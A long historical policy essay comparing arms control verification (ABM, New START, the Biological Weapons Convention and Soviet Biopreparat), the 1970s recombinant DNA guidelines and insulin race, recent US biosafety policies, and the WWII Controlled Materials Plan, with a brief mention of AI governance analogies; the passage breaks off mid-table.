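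Deployed warheads on both sides kept falling for more than a decade after the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, although the treaty's supporters had predicted a new arms race. One likely reason is that the United States built only 44 long-range interceptors, far too few to threaten Russia's deterrent. In 2018, Vladimir Putin presented a series of new weapons designed to get past defences and blamed the American withdrawal for them. Such weapons take many years to develop, and governments pursue them for several reasons, so his speech doesn't prove that the withdrawal was the cause, but it is consistent with the reasoning behind the 1972 treaty.

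### New START and the position in late 2026

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range forces. It allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). The pandemic stopped the inspections in 2020, and they did not resume after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

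Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake agreement between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, Russia says the United States never answered its offer to keep the warhead limits for another year. The United States wants China in any new treaty, and Russia wants Britain and France included too.

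China has never accepted a limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026) cites independent estimates that China had about 620 warheads at the start of 2026, compared with roughly 3,700 in the American military stockpile and 4,400 in the Russian. The Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 by 2030. That would take around 75 to 95 new warheads a year, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute thinks China added only about 20 in 2025.

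At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date and did not mention negotiations on cutting arsenals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) points out that, under older arrangements, Washington and Moscow still warn each other before certain missile launches and run crisis centres around the clock. China has no such agreement with the United States, but it voluntarily gave notice of missile tests in 2024 and 2026.

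Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, proposes that all three countries pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers. All of them are already under that number, and satellites could count the missiles and bombers, so the pledge would require neither cuts nor inspectors. Lewis concedes that it would not limit warheads, and that China's empty silos are hard to classify. The freeze of 1972 could also be verified by satellite and also left warheads unlimited. Lewis presents his proposal only as a way to gain time for talks.

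### The convention without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did, and would restrict its research to defence. It then destroyed its stocks. His advisers considered the weapons unreliable and of little use to a country with nuclear arms. They also worried that the weapons might become cheap enough for poor countries to acquire, so a general ban would suit the United States.

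Because the United States had already given up biological weapons, it had little to lose from a treaty with weak terms. A British draft would have had the United Nations investigate complaints that a country had used such weapons. The version that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1971 instead sent complaints to the Security Council, where either could veto an investigation. This version provided for no inspectors, declarations or permanent organisation.

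The convention bans developing, making or keeping biological weapons but allows work for protective or peaceful purposes. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can look alike from outside, and sometimes from inside. They may differ in intention or quantity, which satellite photographs cannot show.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the treaty. Its military already ran several secret laboratories. In the early 1970s leading biologists persuaded the Communist Party leadership that the country was falling behind in the new genetics, and in 1973 and 1974 the government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug company. Some of its many institutes and factories made real medicines, which helped to hide the rest. Institutes under the Academy of Sciences and the health and agriculture ministries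 also took part, and the programme benefited from the priority Soviet planners gave to all military work.

Ken Alibek, who was second-in-command at Biopreparat before he emigrated to the United States in 1992, put the workforce of the Soviet biological weapons programme at about 60,000 at its peak, roughly half of it in Biopreparat. This is an insider's estimate, and many of those workers did not know the purpose of their work. But even half that number would make it by far the largest such programme in history. Alibek also wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans had never really stopped their own programme. Without inspections, Nixon could not have proved to them that the United States had stopped.

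### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city and raised the matter with Moscow in 1980. They could not prove there had been a leak, and several prominent Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

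One of those scientists was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had earlier encouraged Nixon's government to give up biological weapons. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he and his colleagues were able to work in Sverdlovsk, where two pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes hidden from the KGB. The team interviewed families, copied dates from gravestones and mapped where the victims had been during the day.

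Meselson and six colleagues published the result in *Science* in 1994. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city, and farm animals had died further along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind on 2 April 1979, shortly before the first people fell ill. Bad meat would not have produced this pattern, so the study settled the question for nearly all scientists outside Russia, fifteen years after the outbreak and only once the Soviet state had ended.

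Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, revealed the wider programme to Britain when he defected there in 1989. Britain and the United States confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with Pasechnik's account. Western experts who toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 were convinced that they had seen a weapons programme, but their hosts denied it. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the programme had continued in violation of the convention, and said that military work had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk.

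That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites. The visits ended within a few years because of disputes over access, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. The US State Department has said in its annual compliance reports since 2021 that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

### Attempts to add verification

In 1991 the convention's members began looking for ways to verify compliance. According to a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, which Coe and Vaynman quote, the United States opposed stronger monitoring that year primarily to protect its own biodefence programme, despite what it had just learned about the Soviet Union. Formal talks on a protocol started in 1995. By 2001 the chairman had produced a draft of about 200 pages that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories, accept visits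 and allow investigations of suspected violations.

The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. Its negotiator said the protocol would not catch cheats and would endanger biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Supporters replied that imperfect inspection would still make cheating harder and more expensive. The talks collapsed, and in December the Americans proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate.

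Members already exchanged voluntary reports, and in 2006 they added a small support office. But many countries never file a report, and nobody checks the reports that others file. In 2022 members formed a working group to discuss compliance and verification, among other subjects. It had not agreed on a verification system by the end of 2025.

### Coe and Vaynman's argument

Arms control is usually said to be rare because states fear being cheated. Coe and Vaynman find this explanation incomplete, because a state could remove its rival's fear by letting the rival inspect whatever it liked. They ask why states refuse to do so when an arms race costs both sides so much.

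Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out a small discount for delay, an honest state will stay honest if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that secret work produces a weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects unfinished work. *S* is what the deal saves compared with an arms race or war, *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than if punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from ending the deal, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

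With invented values of *S* = 10, *G* = 50 and *k* = 1, a state with a 10% chance of success must face at least a 33% chance of detection, and a state with a 20% chance of success must face at least an 87.5% chance. A weapon that a country can build quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

The model also implies an upper limit on inspection. Inspectors may learn where a country's forces are, how weak they are or how its leader is guarded, and beyond a certain point the other side would do better to attack than to keep the deal. If this happens once inspectors can detect more than half of all cheating, the state that needs 33% detection can still make a deal, but the one that needs 87.5% cannot. If inspection revealed only whether a country was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

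After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors looking for banned weapons in Iraq needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Organisation. That organisation had hidden weapons, but it also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people on inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the searches, and American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that he had none.

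The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows a way around the problem. The United States at first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors could demand the same. Officials called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have opened even a Kellogg's cereal plant to inspectors. One Soviet factory made a banned missile and a permitted one with identical first stages. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage to identify the missile but revealed little else. Gorbachev's government had meanwhile decided that inspections would mostly embarrass its generals rather than weaken the country.

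### How well the argument fits the two treaties

The missile agreements fit the argument well. Silos and large radars took years to build, so λ was low, and satellites made τ high without either side having to admit inspectors to its bases. Coe and Vaynman call such an agreement a "closed deal" because each side relies on its own intelligence. But the promises not to hide silos or interfere with satellites were a modest form of cooperation, which suggests that the distinction between closed and open monitoring is less sharp than in their model.

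The biological convention fits the model less well. The model predicts no deal without adequate monitoring, yet more than 180 countries have joined the convention. The prediction can be defended, because Coe and Vaynman define a deal by whether the parties refrain from arming, and the Soviet Union did not. But under that definition a treaty that a party signs and breaks counts as no deal, so the model explains Soviet conduct better than it explains why anyone signed. The Americans signed mainly because they had decided to give up biological weapons anyway.

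American conduct in 1991 and 2001 supports the argument more strongly. The United States had seen a vast violation and still refused stronger inspection because it wanted to protect its own secrets. In 2001 it objected that the protocol would reveal too much and still detect too little. Under the model, no agreement is possible in that case.

Biology also casts doubt on the model's assumption that enough access can always bring detection close to certainty. The experts who toured Biopreparat in 1991 saw a great deal but still could not force an admission. Secrecy was only part of the difficulty, because people may dispute the purpose of the work even in a fully open laboratory.

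### What else differed

| | Missile agreements | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Two | More than 180 today |
| What was allowed | Up to 200 interceptors each, later 100, and existing launchers | No weapons, but defensive research |
| American position beforehand | Building a missile defence | Had already renounced the weapons |
| Where complaints went | A private commission of the two countries | UN Security Council, subject to veto |
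| First sign of the main Soviet breach | 1983 | 1979 |
| Soviet or Russian admission | 1989 | 1992 |
| Status | ABM Treaty ended in 2002; freeze expired in 1977 | In force |

Apart from verification, the most important of these differences is probably how each side could respond if the other cheated. A Soviet leader who built a national missile defence could expect the United States to build one too, along with more warheads to defeat the Soviet one. A Soviet leader who broke the biological convention risked embarrassment, but the Americans had said they would never return to such weapons. Nixon's renunciation may have been right, since nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, but it removed the threat of a response in kind.

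A total ban also needs stricter monitoring than a generous limit. Coe and Vaynman observe that the first few nuclear weapons a country hides from a ban matter far more than a few extra on top of a hundred. A handful of undeclared missile-defence interceptors would have made no difference to either country's safety.

The superpowers also had political reasons to keep the missile agreements. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the two governments used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world affairs. Both feared that such challenges could lead to war. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that Nixon's team pursued disarmament, stability and American advantage at the same time in the ABM talks, so officials with different aims could support the same text. The biological convention had fewer powerful defenders in Moscow, where the people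 who knew most about the subject worked for the programme it banned.

The ABM Treaty was easy to verify, but the United States still withdrew from it, openly and with the required notice, because an American government no longer thought the limits served its interests.

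## Genetic engineering rules and the race to make insulin, 1974 to 1982

In the mid-1970s, while the Soviet Union was secretly applying the new genetics to weapons, American biologists publicly debated whether their peaceful work was safe. They voluntarily paused some experiments in 1974. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, made following safety rules a condition of its grants. Three teams then raced to produce human insulin in bacteria, and a private company that was not bound by the rules won.

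### What scientists feared

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for one protein. Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. They can move it into a bacterium with a vector, typically a small ring of DNA that the bacterium copies along with its own as it multiplies. Sometimes the bacterium also makes the added gene's protein. Stanley Cohen of Stanford University, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and two colleagues reported the basic method in November 1973.

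Most of this work used a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. Scientists worried that a bacterium carrying a gene for a toxin, or DNA from a virus that causes tumours, might infect laboratory workers, multiply and spread to other people. Nobody had good evidence about how likely this was. Paul Berg of Stanford had already put off an experiment with a tumour virus because colleagues objected.

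### From a voluntary pause to federal guidelines

Scientists took the first steps themselves. After a 1973 conference, its two chairs wrote to the National Academy of Sciences that the new molecules "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public", according to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*. The Academy set up a committee under Berg. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until the hazards had been assessed. The eleven who signed included Cohen and Boyer, who had invented the method.

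The pause had no legal force, but nobody is known to have broken it. The agreement was easy to keep because it covered only some experiments, few laboratories could do them, and it lasted about seven months.

About 150 scientists met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and voted to end the pause. They agreed that most work could resume, with stricter containment for work they judged riskier, but wanted some experiments to wait. The government had no vote, but NIH and the National Science Foundation helped to pay for the meeting, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

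NIH turned the Asilomar principles into rules. Its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, at first made up mostly of scientists, met immediately after the conference and spent a year on a draft. NIH published the guidelines in July 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one. They also graded bacteria and vectors by how poorly they would survive outside the laboratory. An experiment with human DNA needed much stricter containment than one with DNA from a distant species, partly because human DNA might contain unknown viruses that infect people. The guidelines banned a few experiments and normally limited cultures to 10 litres. Each institution needed a local biosafety committee and had to file a description of its precautions with NIH.

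A scientist who broke the rules could lose NIH funding. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the advisory committee, argues in his foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, then NIH's director, that this was a strong sanction because the federal government provided most of the money for such research. Verification was much weaker because NIH relied on institutions to report on themselves, and in 1977 the office that ran the guidelines had two people, including its head.

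### Three teams and one hormone

People with diabetes were then injecting insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. Anyone who could make human insulin could expect to supply it without relying on slaughterhouses, sell it to a large market, and gain considerable scientific prestige.

At UCSF, William Rutter and Howard Goodman led a team that began with the rat insulin gene, which required less containment than the human one. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a young researcher on the team, copied the gene in bacteria using a vector that NIH had not yet certified. Rutter discussed the problem by telephone with NIH's deputy director, DeWitt Stetten, and on 19 March Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. He repeated the work with another vector, which NIH certified on 18 April. Rutter and Goodman announced the result at a press conference on 23 May and did not mention the first attempt. The second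 vector was technically inferior to the first and less safe, so following the rules did not improve safety in this case.

The NIH office learned of the breach only when a journalist from *Science* called, because Stetten had forgotten Rutter's call until October. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that the experiment had created no hazard and that the researchers said they had destroyed the bacteria as soon as they realised their error. At a Senate hearing that November, Adlai Stevenson III pressed them on why they had been slow to act and then waited months to tell the university's committee. Another UCSF researcher had used the same vector to copy a different gene, so confusion about the vector's status may have been fairly common there. Mary Betlach (2002), in *Early Cloning and Recombinant DNA Technology at Herbert W. Boyer's UCSF Laboratory*, recalls conflicts over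 who could have the new vectors.

Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard was slower. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned recombinant DNA work that required either of the two highest levels of containment. It lifted the ban in February 1977, but then required everyone doing recombinant DNA research in the city, including private companies, to follow the NIH guidelines. By mid-1978 Gilbert's group had bacteria that made rat insulin, but work on the human gene required a P4 laboratory. In September 1978 the group went to use one at Porton Down, a government research site in England once devoted to germ warfare. After weeks of awkward work, they discovered that rat DNA had contaminated their samples and that they had copied the rat gene again, as Stephen Hall recounts in his history of the race, *Invisible Frontiers* (1987).

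Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson had founded Genentech in 1976. The company had chemists at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles build a gene for insulin instead of taking one from human tissue. Human insulin is a chain of 21 amino acids linked to a chain of 30, and biochemists had long known the order of the amino acids. Three letters of DNA specify each amino acid, so the two chains together need only 153 letters, plus a few to mark where to start and stop. Because the DNA had never been in a human cell, it could not carry a hidden human virus, so the main reason for strict containment did not apply.

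The team practised on somatostatin, a hormone with 14 amino acids, and succeeded in 1977. Boyer's university laboratory did part of that work, but nobody had sent NIH the usual document, because Genentech had paid for the experiment. The local committee had not received one either, and the university blamed sloppy paperwork. On 6 September 1978 Genentech announced that it had made human insulin. Eli Lilly, the leading American insulin manufacturer, developed it into a product, and the Food and Drug Administration approved it in October 1982.

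### Did the rules decide the winner?

The breach at UCSF delayed the team's work on the rat gene by only about two months, because Ullrich destroyed the first bacteria 65 days before the press conference. The restrictions on human DNA mattered far more. UCSF published the human insulin gene in late 1979, after NIH relaxed those restrictions, which suggests it could have published earlier if it had been free to start in mid-1977.

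Even then, UCSF might not have won. Once bacteria have the gene, they must also make the protein, and a gene copied from human cells produces a longer molecule that chemists still have to cut to size. The university teams also needed scarce human tissue. Genentech needed none, and its chemists could design their DNA to suit the bacteria. The rules probably widened Genentech's lead, but its method alone might have been enough to win.

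Human growth hormone has 191 amino acids, so encoding it takes at least 573 letters of DNA, too many for chemists of the time to build easily. In 1979 Genentech made the hormone by joining a short synthetic piece of DNA to DNA copied from human tissue. If insulin had been that large, the company would have needed natural human DNA in 1978 and would have had to either accept the same containment as Harvard or openly ignore the guidelines it had said it would follow.

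The rules also gave every team a reason to prefer synthetic DNA. Genentech's founders had good technical reasons for using it, so it is hard to say how much the rules influenced them. But any shift the rules caused was toward a method with less of the feared hazard. The missile freeze of 1972, by contrast, had left the superpowers free to add warheads.

### Why Congress passed no law

Companies that took no federal money could ignore the guidelines. Several bills in 1977 would have closed this gap. A House subcommittee opened hearings on 29 March, and *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (House Committee on Science and Technology, 1977) lists Eli Lilly's vice-president for research among the witnesses.

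The Carter administration wanted a fairly modest law, but Senator Edward Kennedy's bill came to include a separate regulatory commission. Many scientists who had accepted the NIH guidelines thought this went too far and lobbied against it. Members of Congress also disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter local rules such as Cambridge's. Patent lawyers had another objection. *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements* warned universities that the government might be unable to protect the research plans it collected, including plans for work without federal funding.

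The most important reason was probably that the risk began to look smaller while Congress was debating it. Kennedy stopped pushing his bill in the autumn of 1977. The UCSF affair became public at about the same time and briefly revived the case for a law. Stevenson told Rutter and Boyer that if regulation followed, they would have brought it on all their colleagues. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences came close to demanding a full inquiry into UCSF, but Fredrickson advised against it because he thought supporters of a strict law would exploit the result. NIH had to enforce the rules while persuading Congress that scientists could be trusted, so it had a reason not to draw attention to violations.

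Although no law required it, companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted their plans for large-scale production to NIH's advisory committee. Both had much to lose from a public scandal. The committee had to decide whether to meet in private to protect the companies' secrets.

### Relaxing the guidelines

Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. Working in a high-containment laboratory, NIH scientists later put DNA from a mouse virus into the bacteria and found that the DNA was far less infectious to mice in the bacteria than in the virus. NIH took more than two years to finish its first major revision of the guidelines. The revision lowered the requirements for most experiments from January 1979. By about 1982, NIH had left most of the remaining oversight to local committees.

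Karnofsky's worry that governments have trouble getting rid of outdated rules fits the early years of the NIH guidelines better than the later ones. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, one of the organisers of Asilomar, was complaining that NIH was relaxing the guidelines too slowly. Walters thinks their main fault was the lack of a clear procedure for changing them, rather than their initial strictness. Revising them also took up a lot of officials' time. Fredrickson estimated that he spent at least half of his time from 1976 to 1978 on recombinant DNA. But the revisions went quickly once they began, probably because the rules were conditions on grants and NIH could change them without going back to Congress.

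In 1980 and 1981 some of the scientists who had organised Asilomar proposed making the guidelines entirely voluntary. Fredrickson kept some rules mandatory and showed that NIH would punish a serious violation. After Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without authorisation, NIH acted against his existing grants and limited his ability to win new ones for three years.

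### Prudence or needless delay

Critics regard the episode as a damaging false alarm. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon regretted it. The feared epidemics never came, even after NIH relaxed the containment rules and laboratories did vastly more genetic engineering, so it is hard to credit the rules for preventing them. Fredrickson, who had defended the guidelines, concedes that the early restrictions "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". Researchers could not easily test the risks of an experiment that the rules prohibited as too dangerous.

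Walters accepts that recombinant DNA posed no unique danger, but says scientists in 1975 had no firm basis for knowing this. He puts the delay at two or three years at most and considers the caution at least partly justified. The delay to insulin probably did little harm, since patients already had insulin from animals and Genentech was barely affected. A similar delay to a treatment with no substitute could have caused many deaths.

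Walters is more persuasive about the decision to start carefully, but the critics are more persuasive about 1977 and 1978, when evidence of low risk was accumulating and the rules hardly changed. NIH could have kept most of the benefit of caution with fewer drawbacks by setting dates for review in 1976 and paying for risk experiments immediately.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that rules like those for genetic engineering might suit AI that is widely accessible but may pose great risks. The 1976 guidelines had force because one agency funded much of the field. But large AI companies get their money mainly from investors and customers, so a threat to withhold grants would have little effect on them.

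### Funding pauses and bans since 2014

Later American policy has focused on gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In 2011 two teams reported making bird flu transmissible between ferrets, and flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing proposals one by one.

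Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, just before a broader policy was due to take effect. The order suspended federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" and called for new rules. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, weakening a vaccine's protection, and recreating an extinct germ. Research that only might produce such an outcome can go ahead if a new independent body finds that it falls outside the ban.

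This policy has much stronger checks than the 1976 guidelines. Scientists must state in writing whether their work falls under it, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. A scientist whose project may have come under the policy after it began must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators and their institutions can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

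But the 1976 guidelines let most risky experiments proceed at a higher level of containment and move down a level as evidence came in. A funding ban produces much less evidence that could justify relaxing it, although the government has promised to review the policy at least every four years. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy's vague wording could make it too loose or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University expects the policy to discourage infectious disease research in general. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026, and about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. They will stay on hold until agencies have issued guidance and set up the new reviews.

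NIH is also replacing the descendant of the 1976 guidelines. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), its draft would cover work with disease-causing organisms and toxins as well as genetically modified ones, while removing red tape for low-risk research. Comments closed on 19 October. A third measure, issued on 5 November, concerns the companies that make DNA to order. Federally funded buyers will have to use suppliers that verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more letters for dangerous sequences. It takes full effect in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

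All of these rules depend on federal money:

| Rule | Whom or what it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | Recombinant DNA research with NIH funding | Privately funded companies |
| High-risk research policy, July 2026 | Federally funded life-science research; institutions must also report other high-risk work | Institutions with no federal funding |
| NIH draft biosafety policy, August 2026 | Research with biohazards at any institution that receives NIH money | Institutions with no NIH funding |
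| DNA synthesis policy, November 2026 | Federally funded buyers of DNA and of machines that make it | Private buyers; machines already in use |

That gap matters more than it did in the 1970s. According to figures in Walters's foreword, the federal government spent $6.8 billion on health research in 1986 and industry spent $6.2 billion. By 1995, industry was spending $18.6 billion and the federal government $13.4 billion.

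The biologist Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes the November policy will lead suppliers to screen every customer, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, doubts it will be enough, because a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could make those suppliers screen too. Many scientists fought the bills of 1977, but the major American DNA synthesis companies have endorsed a law for the whole market, because firms that screen carefully now have to compete with firms that don't.

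## Central allocation in the American war economy, 1941 to 1945

NIH could set rules for genetic engineers because it paid for much of their research. During the Second World War the US government was heavy industry's largest customer, which gave it similar power, but it used that power to speed up production. The Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission, a civilian agency that built merchant ships, all needed the same steel, copper and aluminium, and each tried to get its own programme finished first. Officials tried several ways to settle this contest and ended with a form of central allocation, the Controlled Materials Plan of 1943.

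*The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) argues that the Plan came too late to have rescued war production, although most histories credit it with doing so.

### When every order had top priority

The government began rating military orders in the summer of 1940. A supplier had to fill orders rated A before those rated B, and B before C, with ten grades within each letter. The ratings did not limit how much anyone could order.

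Suppose a mill can ship 100 tons of steel a month. If it has 60 tons of orders rated A-1 and 60 tons with lower ratings, it ships all of the first group and 40 tons of the second, as officials intended. If the A-1 orders come to 150 tons, the mill must leave 50 tons of them unfilled, and it cannot tell from the ratings which ones matter least.

By 1941 too many orders had the top priority rating, A-1. Officials who gave it to every contract avoided blame if one ran late, and contractors could pass their ratings on to their own suppliers. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten finer grades, and it later added AA and AAA above them, but top-rated orders still exceeded supply, a problem known as "priorities inflation". *Defensive War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history of wartime administration, describes a rating by then as only a "hunting license".

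After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, money stopped being a limit too. Congress appropriated almost $100 billion within six months, and the agencies placed more than $100 billion of contracts in the first half of 1942, more than the American economy had produced in its best year. Some locomotive factories switched to building tanks when the country needed locomotives more.

A new War Production Board under Donald Nelson, a former executive at the retailer Sears, had authority over all of this from January 1942. But Nelson let the Army and Navy place their own contracts because he thought taking over the job would slow production. The Board therefore controlled the supply of metal but had little control over demand.

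In June 1942 the Board ordered thousands of metalworking plants to report their orders, stocks and needs so it could decide how much metal each one might buy. This scheme, the Production Requirements Plan, uncovered large hoards, but the Board had too few staff to run it. Opponents pointed out that a plant whose form went missing might have to close even if it made an essential part for bombsights. According to Time, the scheme eventually failed because of its own red tape.

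### The feasibility dispute

Better sharing could not help much while the agencies were asking for more than the country could make. Robert Nathan chaired the planning committee of the War Production Board, and Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics, headed its research section. They used estimates of national output and the labour force to work out how much war production was possible. In March 1942 the committee and the Board's statisticians began warning that the military's plans were too large. On 6 October Nathan told the Board that industry could not complete the $115 billion of programmes for 1943.

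General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply services, was furious. According to HistoryNet, the military conceded after two weeks of argument that its goals should not far exceed what the country could produce.

Somervell's side had a reasonable case, since high targets can push factories to produce more than they expected. In 1942 industry produced 10% more than the Board's first estimate of its maximum. The Board replied that impossible targets threw production out of balance. A hull is useless without an engine, so steel used for extra hulls adds nothing to the fleet and delays other production. *Full Tide of War*, another part of the official history, reports that some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months while the Navy urgently needed ships to escort convoys.

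The Army had already changed its supply programme for 1942 several times:

| Date of revision | Army programme for 1942 |
|---|---|
| 1 February | $62 billion |
| 6 April | $45 billion |
| 29 May | $38 billion |
| 1 September | $40 billion |
| 12 November | $31 billion |

Most of the reduction came before Nathan's October report, and by November the Army was largely admitting what its suppliers had failed to deliver. The dispute mattered more for 1943. Nelson asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to revise their whole programme, and that year's aircraft target fell from 109,000 in one schedule to a final 86,000. Edelstein's *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) also links the dispute to a key decision about the size of the armed forces.

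Nathan and Kuznets seem to have been right. The Board later valued the munitions, war construction and new factories of 1943 at about $80 billion, although that total may not cover exactly the same items as the $115 billion.

### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who joined the War Production Board in September 1942, based the new Controlled Materials Plan on British practice, a proposal by car engineers and the military's own ideas. The Board announced the plan on 2 November, started it on a trial basis in April 1943 and made it compulsory in July. It covered carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminium in the shapes listed in the Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942).

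Suppose the mills expect to make 16 million tons of steel in a quarter. Each "claimant agency" tells the Board how much it needs, and the requests total 20 million tons, 25% more than the supply. The Board's Requirements Committee then divides up the 16 million. An equal cut would take 20% from every request, but the committee can cut less urgent programmes more deeply. There were seven claimant agencies at the start and fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943).

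| Claimant | Request (million tons) | Allotment (million tons) | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 8.0 | 6.0 | 25% |
| Navy | 5.0 | 4.5 | 10% |
| Maritime Commission | 3.0 | 2.7 | 10% |
| All others | 4.0 | 2.8 | 30% |
| Total | 20.0 | 16.0 | 20% |

Each agency then had to fit its plans to its allotment. The Navy might tell a yard that had planned 30 escort ships, at 1,000 tons of steel each, to build 27. It would give the yard 27,000 tons and an allotment number, which worked like a ration ticket. The yard would use 18,900 tons to order hull plate and pass the other 8,100 to its engine maker, which might pass some on to its own suppliers. Every order to a mill carried an allotment number, and the mill reported its shipments to the Board. Cheating was a crime, punishable by a fine of $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

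Unlike a priority rating, an allotment specified how much metal a user could get in a given period. Allotments also let officials match the supply of one metal to that of another. For example, if each escort ship needs 50 tons of copper and the yard can get only 1,200 tons, it can finish only 24 ships. If the yard has 3,000 tons more steel than those ships need, that steel should go to another user.

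Some manufacturers sold small quantities to a wide range of customers, which made it impractical to trace each sale back to an agency. The Board gave these manufacturers their allotments directly.

The system gave agencies a reason to exaggerate, since an agency that expected a 20% cut could protect itself by asking for 25% more than it needed. In the last quarter of 1943 the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, 27.5% more than the estimated supply of 15.4 million. The Board allotted nearly 17 million, possibly to keep pressure on the mills, but the agencies passed only 15.9 million on to their main contractors. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think steel was no longer very scarce by then, since people seldom waste ration tickets for something they badly need.

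Enforcement was also weak at first. The office that allocated aluminium to aircraft makers apparently overstated its needs, then did not make them cut production when the Board gave it less than it requested.

The Plan rationed metal but not valves, motors or bearings, which were often scarcer. Agencies went on competing for these parts with priority ratings, and a factory with too many top-rated orders filled them in order of arrival. The Navy might therefore get electrical equipment for a ship a year away from launch while the Army waited for equipment it needed urgently. The Board was already scheduling deliveries of a few scarce parts, such as compressors and jewel bearings, and in 1943 it extended this control to more parts.

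### Did the Plan raise output?

American munitions output rose about twentyfold in four years. The Board's figures, in 1943 prices, are:

| Year | Munitions output |
|---|---|
| 1940 | $2.8 billion |
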